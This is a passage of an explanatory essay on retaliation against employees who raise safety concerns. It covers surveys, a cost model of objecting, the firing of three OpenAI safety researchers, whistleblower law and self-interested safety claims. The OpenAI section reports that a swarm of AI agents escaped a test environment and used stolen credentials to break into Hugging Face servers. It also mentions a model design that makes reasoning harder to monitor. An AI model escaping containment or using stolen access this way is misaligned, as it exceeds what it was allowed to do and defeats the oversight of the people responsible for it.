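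Surveys give lower rates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2025), in its *Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report*, asked more than 2,800 American employees about their experiences in 2023. Forty-six per cent had observed misconduct, and 64% of those had reported it. The rate of perceived retaliation was 49%. The same organisation's surveys had found a rate of 22% in 2011. Retaliation then included anything from snubs by colleagues to pay cuts, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012). The rate had doubled to 44% by the time of the *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Workplaces may have become harsher, but such a large increase could also reflect changes in the survey or in what employees regard as retaliation.

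Companies find much less retaliation when they investigate themselves. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The organisations upheld 16% of the retaliation complaints.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | Whose cases | Who decides that it was retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | The employee | 82% retaliated against |
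| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud against the government | The employee, in court filings | 79% retaliated against |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | American employees in a general survey | The employee | 49% perceived retaliation |
| NAVEX | People who complained of retaliation | The organisation | 16% of complaints upheld |

Unlike the other figures, the NAVEX figure is the share of retaliation complaints that the employer upheld. A company could uphold 16% of these complaints whether it had punished most of its objectors or hardly any. The employer is also judging its own conduct, which biases it against finding retaliation. Employees are biased the other way, because someone who is passed over for promotion after complaining will naturally blame the complaint, even if they were never likely to be promoted.

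The wording of the question also affects the results. EY's *Global Integrity Report* asked people whether they had faced retaliation themselves or seen bad consequences for someone who reported misconduct. Four in ten board members said they had, compared with 16% of employees. Board members may see more cases, and everyone who knows about a single dismissal can answer "yes".

A retaliation rate based on people who reported leaves out those who kept quiet. Suppose 100 employees each notice a problem. Half have tolerant managers who would punish 10% of reports, and half have harsh managers who would punish 60%. If everyone reports, the managers punish 35 people, or 35%. If fear silences 40 of the 50 employees with harsh managers, the managers punish 11 of the 60 people who report, or 18%. The measured rate falls by almost half, although each manager is as likely to punish a report as before.

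Trends in retaliation are hard to interpret. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that retaliation fell between 2020 and 2023, but so did the share of witnesses who reported misconduct, from 71% to 64%. Managers may have become less likely to retaliate, or more of the employees with reason to fear retaliation may have stayed silent.

### The objector's calculation

The stopping rule compares the risk of an accident with the losses from delay, whoever bears them. An employee deciding whether to object also has to consider what she could lose herself.

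Suppose an engineer sees a 5% chance that a product will cause an accident costing $50 million, and a delay to fix it would cost $1 million. Proceeding costs $2.5 million on average, so the company should stop, and would be $1.5 million better off on average if it did. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her objection would change the decision. Objecting is therefore worth

10% × $1.5 million = $150,000

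on average, nearly all of it to other people. If managers retaliate, she expects to lose $100,000 in pay, and she puts the chance of that at 30%. Objecting therefore costs her $30,000 on average.

Objecting is clearly worthwhile for everyone taken together, but she would bear the whole cost herself, perhaps within weeks, while the accident may be years away and will probably never happen. If she cared only about her own finances, she would say nothing. If she also cares about other people, she will object if she values a dollar of their losses at 20 cents or more of her own money ($30,000 ÷ $150,000). Someone who sincerely believes in the hazard and cares about the victims, but not quite that much, would stay silent, so her silence would be poor evidence that she thinks the product is safe.

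Now suppose the company dismisses a colleague for raising a different objection. The engineer's 30% had been an average of two possibilities. She thought there was a one-in-three chance that her managers were the sort who punish 70% of objectors, and a two-in-three chance that they punish only 10%. A dismissal is much more likely under the first sort, so by the ordinary rules of probability she should now think it 78% likely that she works for them. Her estimate of the risk of retaliation rises to

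78% × 70% + 22% × 10% ≈ 57%.

Objecting now costs her $57,000 on average, so she will object only if she values a stranger's dollar at 38 cents or more. If the dismissal also convinces her that managers don't listen, and she halves her estimate of the chance that objecting will change the decision, that minimum rises to 76 cents.

Every colleague who hears about the dismissal can make the same calculation. If 100 colleagues are spread evenly from caring nothing for strangers to valuing a stranger's dollar as much as their own, about 80 would have objected before the dismissal and only 24 would afterwards. The dismissal would silence the other 56, and this chilling effect can occur even if the company didn't intend it. A dismissal for good reasons has the same effect if colleagues wrongly believe that the objection caused it.

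In this example, seeing an objection tolerated changes the engineer's estimate less than seeing one punished. If she had seen her managers accept an objection without punishing anyone, her estimate would have fallen only from 30% to 19%. After the dismissal, she would have to see two such cases before her estimate fell back below 30%. People also tend to hear about a dismissal, but they may never hear about an objection that a manager handles well.

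The numbers are invented, and real people don't make the decision this calmly. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. In their study, 26 of the 34 interviewees who had stayed silent about a problem believed that colleagues also knew about it and felt unable to raise it. Managers would find it harder to punish or ignore those colleagues if they objected together, but each may wait for somebody else to go first.

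There is some direct evidence that employees learn to stay silent by watching what happens to others. One interviewee, who worked in advertising, had "seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns" about broken promises. Another kept quiet because a colleague had already raised the same matter and the boss had told the colleague to expect nothing more. These accounts show that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how many people a typical dismissal silences.

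Surveys show how common fear of retaliation is. According to the CFA Institute, 46% of Americans who saw wrongdoing in 2011 and did not report it gave this fear as the reason. In a 2026 survey by Outten & Golden, an American employment law firm, 73% of respondents felt comfortable voicing concerns or dissent, 10% did not and 17% couldn't say. Yet a third of respondents said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting unethical or illegal conduct, Fair Play Talks reported. People may feel free to disagree about ordinary matters and still be afraid to report serious ones. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject.

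### Mistaken complaints and personal grievances

Some complaints are wrong, and some are about a quarrel with a manager. At the median organisation in the NAVEX data, investigators upheld 44% of reports. Although some of the rest may have been true but hard to prove, a manager who assumed that every complaint was correct would often be mistaken.

Investigators upheld about 40% of complaints about workplace conduct, the largest category, which includes incivility, and 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property. The threat reports are the closest to safety objections, but they are easier to check than a disputed forecast about a new design, because someone can often go and look.

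If an organisation could never dismiss anyone who had complained, an inspector about to lose his job for missing defects could protect himself by filing a complaint about his manager. The company would have to keep him, he would go on missing defects, and a rule meant to protect safety would make the product more dangerous. Managers who saw this happen might start to treat sincere complaints as tactics too.

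Dyck and colleagues found a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal in 29% of the fraud cases with a named employee. They couldn't tell whether the company had fired these employees for complaining internally or the employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for losing their jobs.

The sensible rule is to forbid dismissing employees because they complained, but not to forbid every dismissal that follows a complaint. Applying it requires judging whether the employee would have been dismissed without the complaint. Warnings on file from before the complaint would help, as would evidence of how the company treated employees with similar records who had never complained. Laws that protect whistleblowers have to make much the same distinction.

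Encouraging people to report fraud does not seem to have led to a large increase in baseless claims. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more rewarding. In the affected districts, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen. The finding may not apply to internal complaints, because a lawsuit takes years and a great deal of effort, while a troublesome employee can complain internally with very little.

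### Staff at AI companies

Evidence about the companies that build frontier models is much thinner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection for their employees. Its post *Call on AI Companies* reports, from interviews with current and former insiders, that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One described being "not well-informed" about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", similar to what Milliken's interviewees feared. A few quotations gathered by a campaigning group can't show how common these views are.

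AIWI has also worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey, open in 2026 to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they have, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Employees who already worry about the subject are more likely to answer, so the respondents will not be a random sample. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to exclude impostors through indirect checks, such as questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

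AIWI has collected cases of insiders who spoke up, 6 named and 16 anonymous. In the latest year it covered, far more people raised concerns anonymously through journalists than under their own names. This is what we would expect if employees weigh the risk of retaliation before speaking up, because hiding their names lowers that risk.

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a larger survey, of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical behaviour by an AI system inside the company, yet 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The executives could easily make this mistake in good faith, because employees who are afraid to complain rarely tell them so.

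## Safety researchers dismissed by AI companies

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny it, and Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were retaliation or ordinary discipline.

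### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, and get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

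On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. That month its security team called the three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Journal's reporting. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another outside safety group. It found chats with him that used disappearing messages.

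OpenAI has publicly explained the dismissals only in general terms. It first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, and then a "significant breach of trust". The three have given more specific accounts on X and in a joint letter, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes at length.

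| | Reason for the dismissal, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was the way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was following company policy |
| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and IT did not act on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |
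| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third-party safety organisations" | Directors and executives supported his work. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

The three published the letter on 8 October and addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Much of the letter was about the people still at OpenAI. The three wrote that the abrupt dismissals, and what the company had said about them, had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing and why. They also asked it to honour its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, and said they feared it would use their dismissal as a reason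 to end METR's work.

OpenAI gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three and agreed with their recommendations. The memo included the line "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The next day the company repeated this in a public statement and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). But it did not directly answer TechCrunch's question about which policies the three had allegedly broken.

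### What an outsider can establish

The denials are weak evidence, because a company that had fired people for objecting would deny it, and an employee who had leaked would also deny leaking.

Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety groups, or that Wang opened an executive's email. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI had authorised the contacts and whether outsiders received anything confidential. It was probably unclear in practice which contacts were authorised, because OpenAI had itself given METR and Redwood Research some access for six days after the Hugging Face breach (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Greenblatt worked for one of these groups, but that does not mean he was cleared to hear about Astra, or to hear about it on Signal.

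Outsiders can't say what information OpenAI is complaining about. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, while the Journal's later account refers to model designs. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because many people who work near sensitive subjects use that setting out of habit, and a leaker would choose it too. If the messages are gone, Korbak, Balesni and Wang have also lost evidence that might have cleared them.

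OpenAI has reasons to say little. It can't describe a leaked design without spreading it further, and employers often avoid discussing individual staff in public. It also had reason to worry about security, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. None of this explains why it didn't name the policies, since it could presumably have done so without revealing anything about the design.

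The silence does harm even if the dismissals were justified. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If employees don't know which rule a colleague broke, they can't be sure they aren't breaking it too, so their safest course is to avoid outside safety groups altogether, even for work the company wants done. No survey has measured whether OpenAI's staff have reacted this way, and the letter's claim that they have comes from people with an interest in the matter.

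On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The answer to that last question could be the most useful, because it could show whether there is a pattern.

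The letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers". Casar was not a neutral investigator, since he had said on the day of the first reports, before anyone outside knew what the three had shared, that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Individual members of Congress also cannot make a company reply. California's attorney general can, and had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI that week, but for an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, not the dismissals.

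The lawmakers' letter also makes an allegation that concerns safety more directly. Citing The New York Times, it says two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the executives answered a safety warning by citing the release schedule, which would be a serious failure whether or not Wang, Korbak and Balesni broke any rule.

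### Earlier disputes

OpenAI had previously fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Until his dismissal in April 2024, he worked on the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He denies leaking anything and says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which he describes as normal practice at the time.

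Aschenbrenner gives a different reason for his dismissal. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets better against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8*, a blog post summarising an interview with Aschenbrenner, that human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it. Aschenbrenner says the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him. He also says that investigators asked about his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told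 the board about it before he joined.

If Aschenbrenner's account of the conversation is right, somebody at the company connected the memo with the penalty, which is strong evidence about motive. Few employees hear anything so explicit. But he is the only public source for the conversation, and he may also have shared something he shouldn't have. His account allows for that, since a warning for the document would have implied that he had done something wrong.

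In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired an executive responsible for product policy after she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The official reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Disputes like this are even harder to judge from outside because they involve a third person. If the colleague's complaint was honest, the company owed him a proper investigation, even though the executive had objected to the plan.

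In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For many of them, this equity was most of what they owned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed silent because they were contented or because they had signed. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though he may have signed them without reading that part.

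OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, could speak about other departures that summer. Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks). Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated, just "people sort of individually giving up". The public might not have heard this explanation under the old agreements, but it is one former colleague's impression, and OpenAI was also losing staff in other areas.

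The change had a visible effect in October 2026, when Wang, Korbak and Balesni publicly criticised OpenAI within about a week of losing their jobs. Former employees normally still owe a company confidentiality, however, so they can say they were treated unfairly but may not be able to publish the messages and documents that would show it.

### When the stated reason is a broken rule

A pretext is a stated reason for a decision that is not the real reason, though it can still be true. Safety staff are unusually vulnerable to dismissal on a pretext because their work requires them to handle sensitive material and often to discuss it with outsiders. Someone who checks whether people can still monitor a new model has to know how the model works, and someone who works with METR has to decide, often quickly, how much to tell it. People who do this every week will sometimes overstep slightly.

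Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers at a company have told an outside colleague more than the rules allow. Ten of the 100 are known critics of the company, and they break the rules as often as everyone else. If managers search only the critics' phones, they should expect to find four people who broke the rules. They can then dismiss those four for real breaches, while the other 36 keep their jobs. The stated reasons would all be accurate, but these four would have been singled out because they criticised the company.

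The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose that 20 people knew enough about a new model's design to have leaked it, and that 12 of them were safety researchers because monitoring the model was their job. If the company had picked three of the 20 at random, the chance that all three would be safety researchers would have been

12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 ≈ 19%.

If one in 20 OpenAI employees worked on safety, the chance that three employees picked at random would all work on safety would be about one in 8,000. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers therefore looks damning when compared with the whole staff, but it would be unremarkable in a group where most people worked on safety. The right comparison is with employees who had the same access and the same sort of contact with outsiders, and only OpenAI knows who they are.

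How the company treated other employees who did similar things is probably the best possible evidence. OpenAI's explanation would be hard to believe if an engineer with no record of objecting had sent similar messages to a friend at another laboratory and received only a reminder, but much more credible if the company had dismissed him too. Wang's case calls for a similar check on what happens to other employees who keep access to someone's email when they no longer need it.

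The timing of the dismissals is weaker evidence than people on either side tend to assume. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a month after the Astra article, which is consistent with a search for a leaker. But CNBC reported that all three had also posted on X in September, either calling for laboratories to slow down or drawing attention to safety concerns. Korbak and Balesni had also just finished working on an embarrassing investigation. The date on which the security team first listed the researchers' names would be more informative. If the team listed them before the article appeared, a search for its source could not be the reason. If it listed them only after checking who had access to the design, the company's account would be considerably more credible.

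OpenAI says that its policies were "clear", while the letter says that policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be right if an old rule on confidential information was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an evaluator whom the company had invited in. An investigator should look for a written rule that existed before the conduct, that the three had seen, and that a reasonable person in Korbak's position would have understood as forbidding what he did. Korbak's complaint that he was given a reason only verbally also matters, because a written reason is harder to change later.

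Some of these claims would be quick to check. Wang says she asked IT to remove her access and told the executive about the email within minutes, so there should be a timestamped support request and message. If both exist, her version of that incident is probably right, though OpenAI could still have found other violations. Balesni says directors and executives supported his work, which they could confirm or deny.

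OpenAI's security team works for the people whose decision is in question, so its findings alone can't settle the matter. The board could hire outside lawyers and give them the access logs, the surviving messages and the files on comparable cases. If some directors did support Balesni's work, they would be witnesses and should not supervise the review. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report that any outside body had tested either side's account. A lawsuit can also produce such evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other. A former xAI engineer went to court in June 2026. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and many employment contracts require private arbitration instead.

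### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

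The law protects the report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent these disclosures, and the largest must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

METR and Redwood Research are not on that list. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who wrote that Californian law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company but not to "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that would protect sharing with an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would have no firm opinion on them until more was known.

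There is a good case for Bullock's view. A company cannot recover a trade secret once it is out, a private group has no public duty to keep it, and almost anyone can call themselves a safety organisation. A public authority can at least order a remedy. But the official recipient may not have the time or expertise to act. David Lochridge took his complaint about the Titan to the proper federal agency, which never began an investigation. An attorney general's office would probably struggle, as METR's staff would not, to judge whether a new model design makes dangerous behaviour harder to spot. One compromise would be to protect disclosures to evaluators already under contract with the developer, since they will have agreed to keep its secrets.

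The gap may matter less to Korbak than it seems. If OpenAI had authorised what he told METR, he broke no rule and didn't need a whistleblower law to excuse it. His dispute with the company would then be about what his job allowed him to disclose.

The three might also be protected for what they said inside OpenAI. If one of them had warned a manager of a danger that SB 53 covers, the company could not lawfully dismiss that person for the warning, even if he or she had also talked to outsiders. The employee would first have to show that the warning was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. OpenAI, which holds the records, would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. It is not publicly known whether any of the three gave such a warning.

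Federal law has no equivalent written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, but it was still in committee at the end of that year. The bill would protect staff who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial danger from AI. It would also prevent employers from making staff sign these rights away. But it would cover only reports to regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or people inside the company, so it would not cover a private message to Greenblatt either.

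The European Union goes further in some respects. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of listed EU laws, either internally or to an authority, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had another justification. The directive also protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of law, so a worker who fears a hazard that no rule addresses has weaker protection than under SB 53. Oddly, a worker may also be safer in an emergency if she publishes a warning than if she shows it privately to a competent evaluator.

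### Unreleased models

These limits matter most for models that nobody outside a company can examine. According to the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which Constantin describes, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to continue the pause until there was independent oversight.

Without such oversight, warnings about these models have to come mostly from staff. SB 53 could protect an employee who told a manager or the attorney general that one of the models posed a specific catastrophic danger. Bullock reads the law as not protecting an employee who told the press.

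Holding back a release does not make such warnings unnecessary, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment.

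## Safety claims that serve another purpose

Stockton Rush said "industry players" were using safety to keep newcomers out of the submersible business. He had little evidence, but other companies and professions have made safety arguments that also protected their income. In the best-documented cases, at least part of the hazard was real.

### Edison and alternating current

From 1882 Thomas Edison's company sold electricity as direct current, which flows one way. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, and the heat lost in a wire depends on the square of the current, so the loss falls by a factor of 100. Westinghouse could therefore supply distant customers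 more cheaply, through thin copper wires, while Edison's stations had to be within about a mile of their customers. But the high voltage also made Westinghouse's wires more dangerous.

In 1887 the Edison Electric Light Company published a pamphlet, *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*, which reprinted reports of horrific deaths from high-voltage alternating current and praised Edison's system. The next summer Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who presented himself as independent, gave demonstrations in New York with help from Edison's laboratory. He gave a dog direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics said the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so a few days later he killed three more with alternating current alone. In August 1889 the New York Sun printed letters stolen from Brown's office,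 which showed that he had been working with Edison's company and another competitor of Westinghouse, which sold alternating-current systems.

That October a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a crowd. Three days later the editor of the North American Review telegraphed Edison to ask for a few hundred words on "the means of avoiding the dangers from electric wires in our streets", according to a letter Edison wrote that day. Edison's article, *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, was ten pages long. He wrote that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops, and that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely.

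Edison probably believed much of this. He had buried his own wires from the start, at great expense, and in a private letter of 1886 he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months. Alternating current also stops the heart more easily than direct current at the same voltage. But he went beyond the evidence when he said that nobody could make it safe. Engineers made it safe with better insulation, buried cables and fuses, and the company that absorbed Edison's in 1892 sold alternating current itself. His warning about the deadly wires hanging over the streets deserved attention even though he stood to profit from it, but accepting his remedy would have meant giving up cheap electricity unnecessarily.

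### Repairing phones and ovens

Many manufacturers make it hard for customers or independent shops to repair their products by withholding parts and manuals, gluing in batteries or locking the software. These restrictions steer customers to the manufacturer's own repair network or to a new product. Manufacturers say the restrictions protect people from injury. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, examined that argument in *Nixing the Fix* (2021).

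Some of the hazards are real. The capacitors in a microwave oven can hold a dangerous charge even when the oven is unplugged, and a punctured lithium battery can catch fire. The relevant question was whether independent repairs cause more injuries than authorised ones, and the FTC had asked for data on this. Manufacturers cited one incident, from 2011, in which a phone overheated on an Australian aircraft after an unauthorised repairer had apparently left a small screw in the battery bay. They gave no evidence that authorised repairers were more careful.

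A single incident can't show which kind of repair is riskier, and as the FTC pointed out, brand-new phones have caught fire too. Independent garages repair cars every day, although cars contain petrol and battery acid. Some manufacturers may even have increased the danger. The 18650, a common battery cell, comes in one size but several chemistries, and fitting the wrong one can start a fire. Labelling the chemistry would reduce that risk without keeping independent repairers out.

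The FTC found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications, but this doesn't mean that independent repair is equally safe. The FTC said when it announced the report that the findings came mainly from what people had chosen to submit. Better data may not exist. The Food and Drug Administration looked at 4,301 reports of problems allegedly involving outside servicing of medical devices, and only three had enough information to link the servicing to a death. The agency concluded that the evidence could not show whether there was a widespread problem.

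The FTC also judged the restrictions by their effect on customers rather than the manufacturers' intentions, so it could reject the safety argument for lack of evidence without deciding whether anyone had made it in bad faith.

### Pilots and the size of the crew

In 1980 the US aviation regulator approved a new airliner, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. A pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, insisted on three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the government agreed to set up a task force in a deal that averted a pilots' walkout. The task force's three members concluded unanimously that a crew of two was enough and that safety did not justify a third crew member.

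*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) nevertheless rejected the view that the union cared only about jobs, on the grounds that unnecessary wages could ruin the airlines and put pilots out of work. That is a weak argument, because a union can win some unnecessary jobs without bankrupting anyone. A better sign of sincerity is that pilots' opinions depended on what they were used to. Those who flew in crews of two tended to think two were as safe as three, while those who flew in crews of three tended to doubt it.

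In 1980, aircraft with two-person crews made 42% of scheduled passenger departures and had no fatal accidents. Aircraft with larger crews had none that year either, so the figures show that both arrangements were very safe but not which was safer.

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone on long flights while the other sleeps. ALPA opposes this. *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022), an article in the union's magazine, blames the idea on "special-interest groups focused only on the bottom line". The union's opponents had earlier made the same charge against it.

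The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal, published as *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and the available sensors could not match a human colleague. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot also has nobody to check his decisions. In one simulator session, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot came back.

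Rutten and colleagues concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that flying alone would cause more accidents. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, and one of the simulator experiments had few participants. EASA thinks a "Smart Cockpit" could eventually make such flights possible, but it wants the technology proven with two pilots first, which leaves the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard.

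ALPA had the same interest in pilots' jobs in 1981 and in 2025. Independent experts rejected its argument in 1981 and largely supported it in 2025 because the evidence about the aircraft was different, so nobody could have predicted either result from the union's interest in jobs alone.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist at the FTC, called the alliances that form in such cases "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could defend the ban with the Baptists' reasons and still please the bootleggers.

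The bootlegger would support the ban whether or not Sunday drinking did any harm, so his support is no evidence about the harm. It isn't evidence that the Baptists are insincere either, since they would hold the same view if there were no bootleggers. The Baptists' sincerity doesn't show that the ban works or that nobody makes money from it. Anyone judging the ban has to examine each of these questions separately.

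Bootleggers, however, care how the rule is written. They gain from a ban on selling alcohol, but a law that stopped people drinking would ruin them. An interested party can therefore distort the remedy even when the hazard is real. Edison, who was both Baptist and bootlegger, did this when he answered a question about dangerous street wires by proposing to ban his competitor's product.

### Inside an organisation

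Doctors can also use safety claims against a competitor. A clear example is *Patrick v. Burget*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic dominated the staff of the only hospital. They started a review of his work there, and a committee recommended ending his right to practise at the hospital, saying that his care of patients was below standard. He resigned and sued. A jury found that the clinic's partners had acted to reduce competition. An appeals court overturned the verdict on other grounds but still found substantial evidence of bad faith, and the Supreme Court restored the verdict.

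The verdict didn't establish that Patrick was a good surgeon. Hospitals need doctors to report dangerous colleagues, and often the best judges of a surgeon are his competitors, the other surgeons in the same town. While the case was under way, Congress protected reviewers from most claims for damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care and followed a fair procedure. Doctors can therefore file honest reports more safely, though the same protection makes dishonest reports harder to punish.

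There seems to be no equally well-documented case of one team raising a safety concern to block another team's project. This surely happens, but it would leave little evidence. Patrick lost his livelihood and could demand documents in court, whereas a team whose project stalls usually moves on to another one.

Examples of organisations using safety as publicity are much easier to find. The Edison pamphlet is an early one. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of recklessness in September 2026, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company's models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and that it had been the first laboratory to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Both statements may be true, but they also promote the company.

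### The charge against AI companies

Critics accuse the leading AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their technology to obtain regulation that their competitors cannot afford. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

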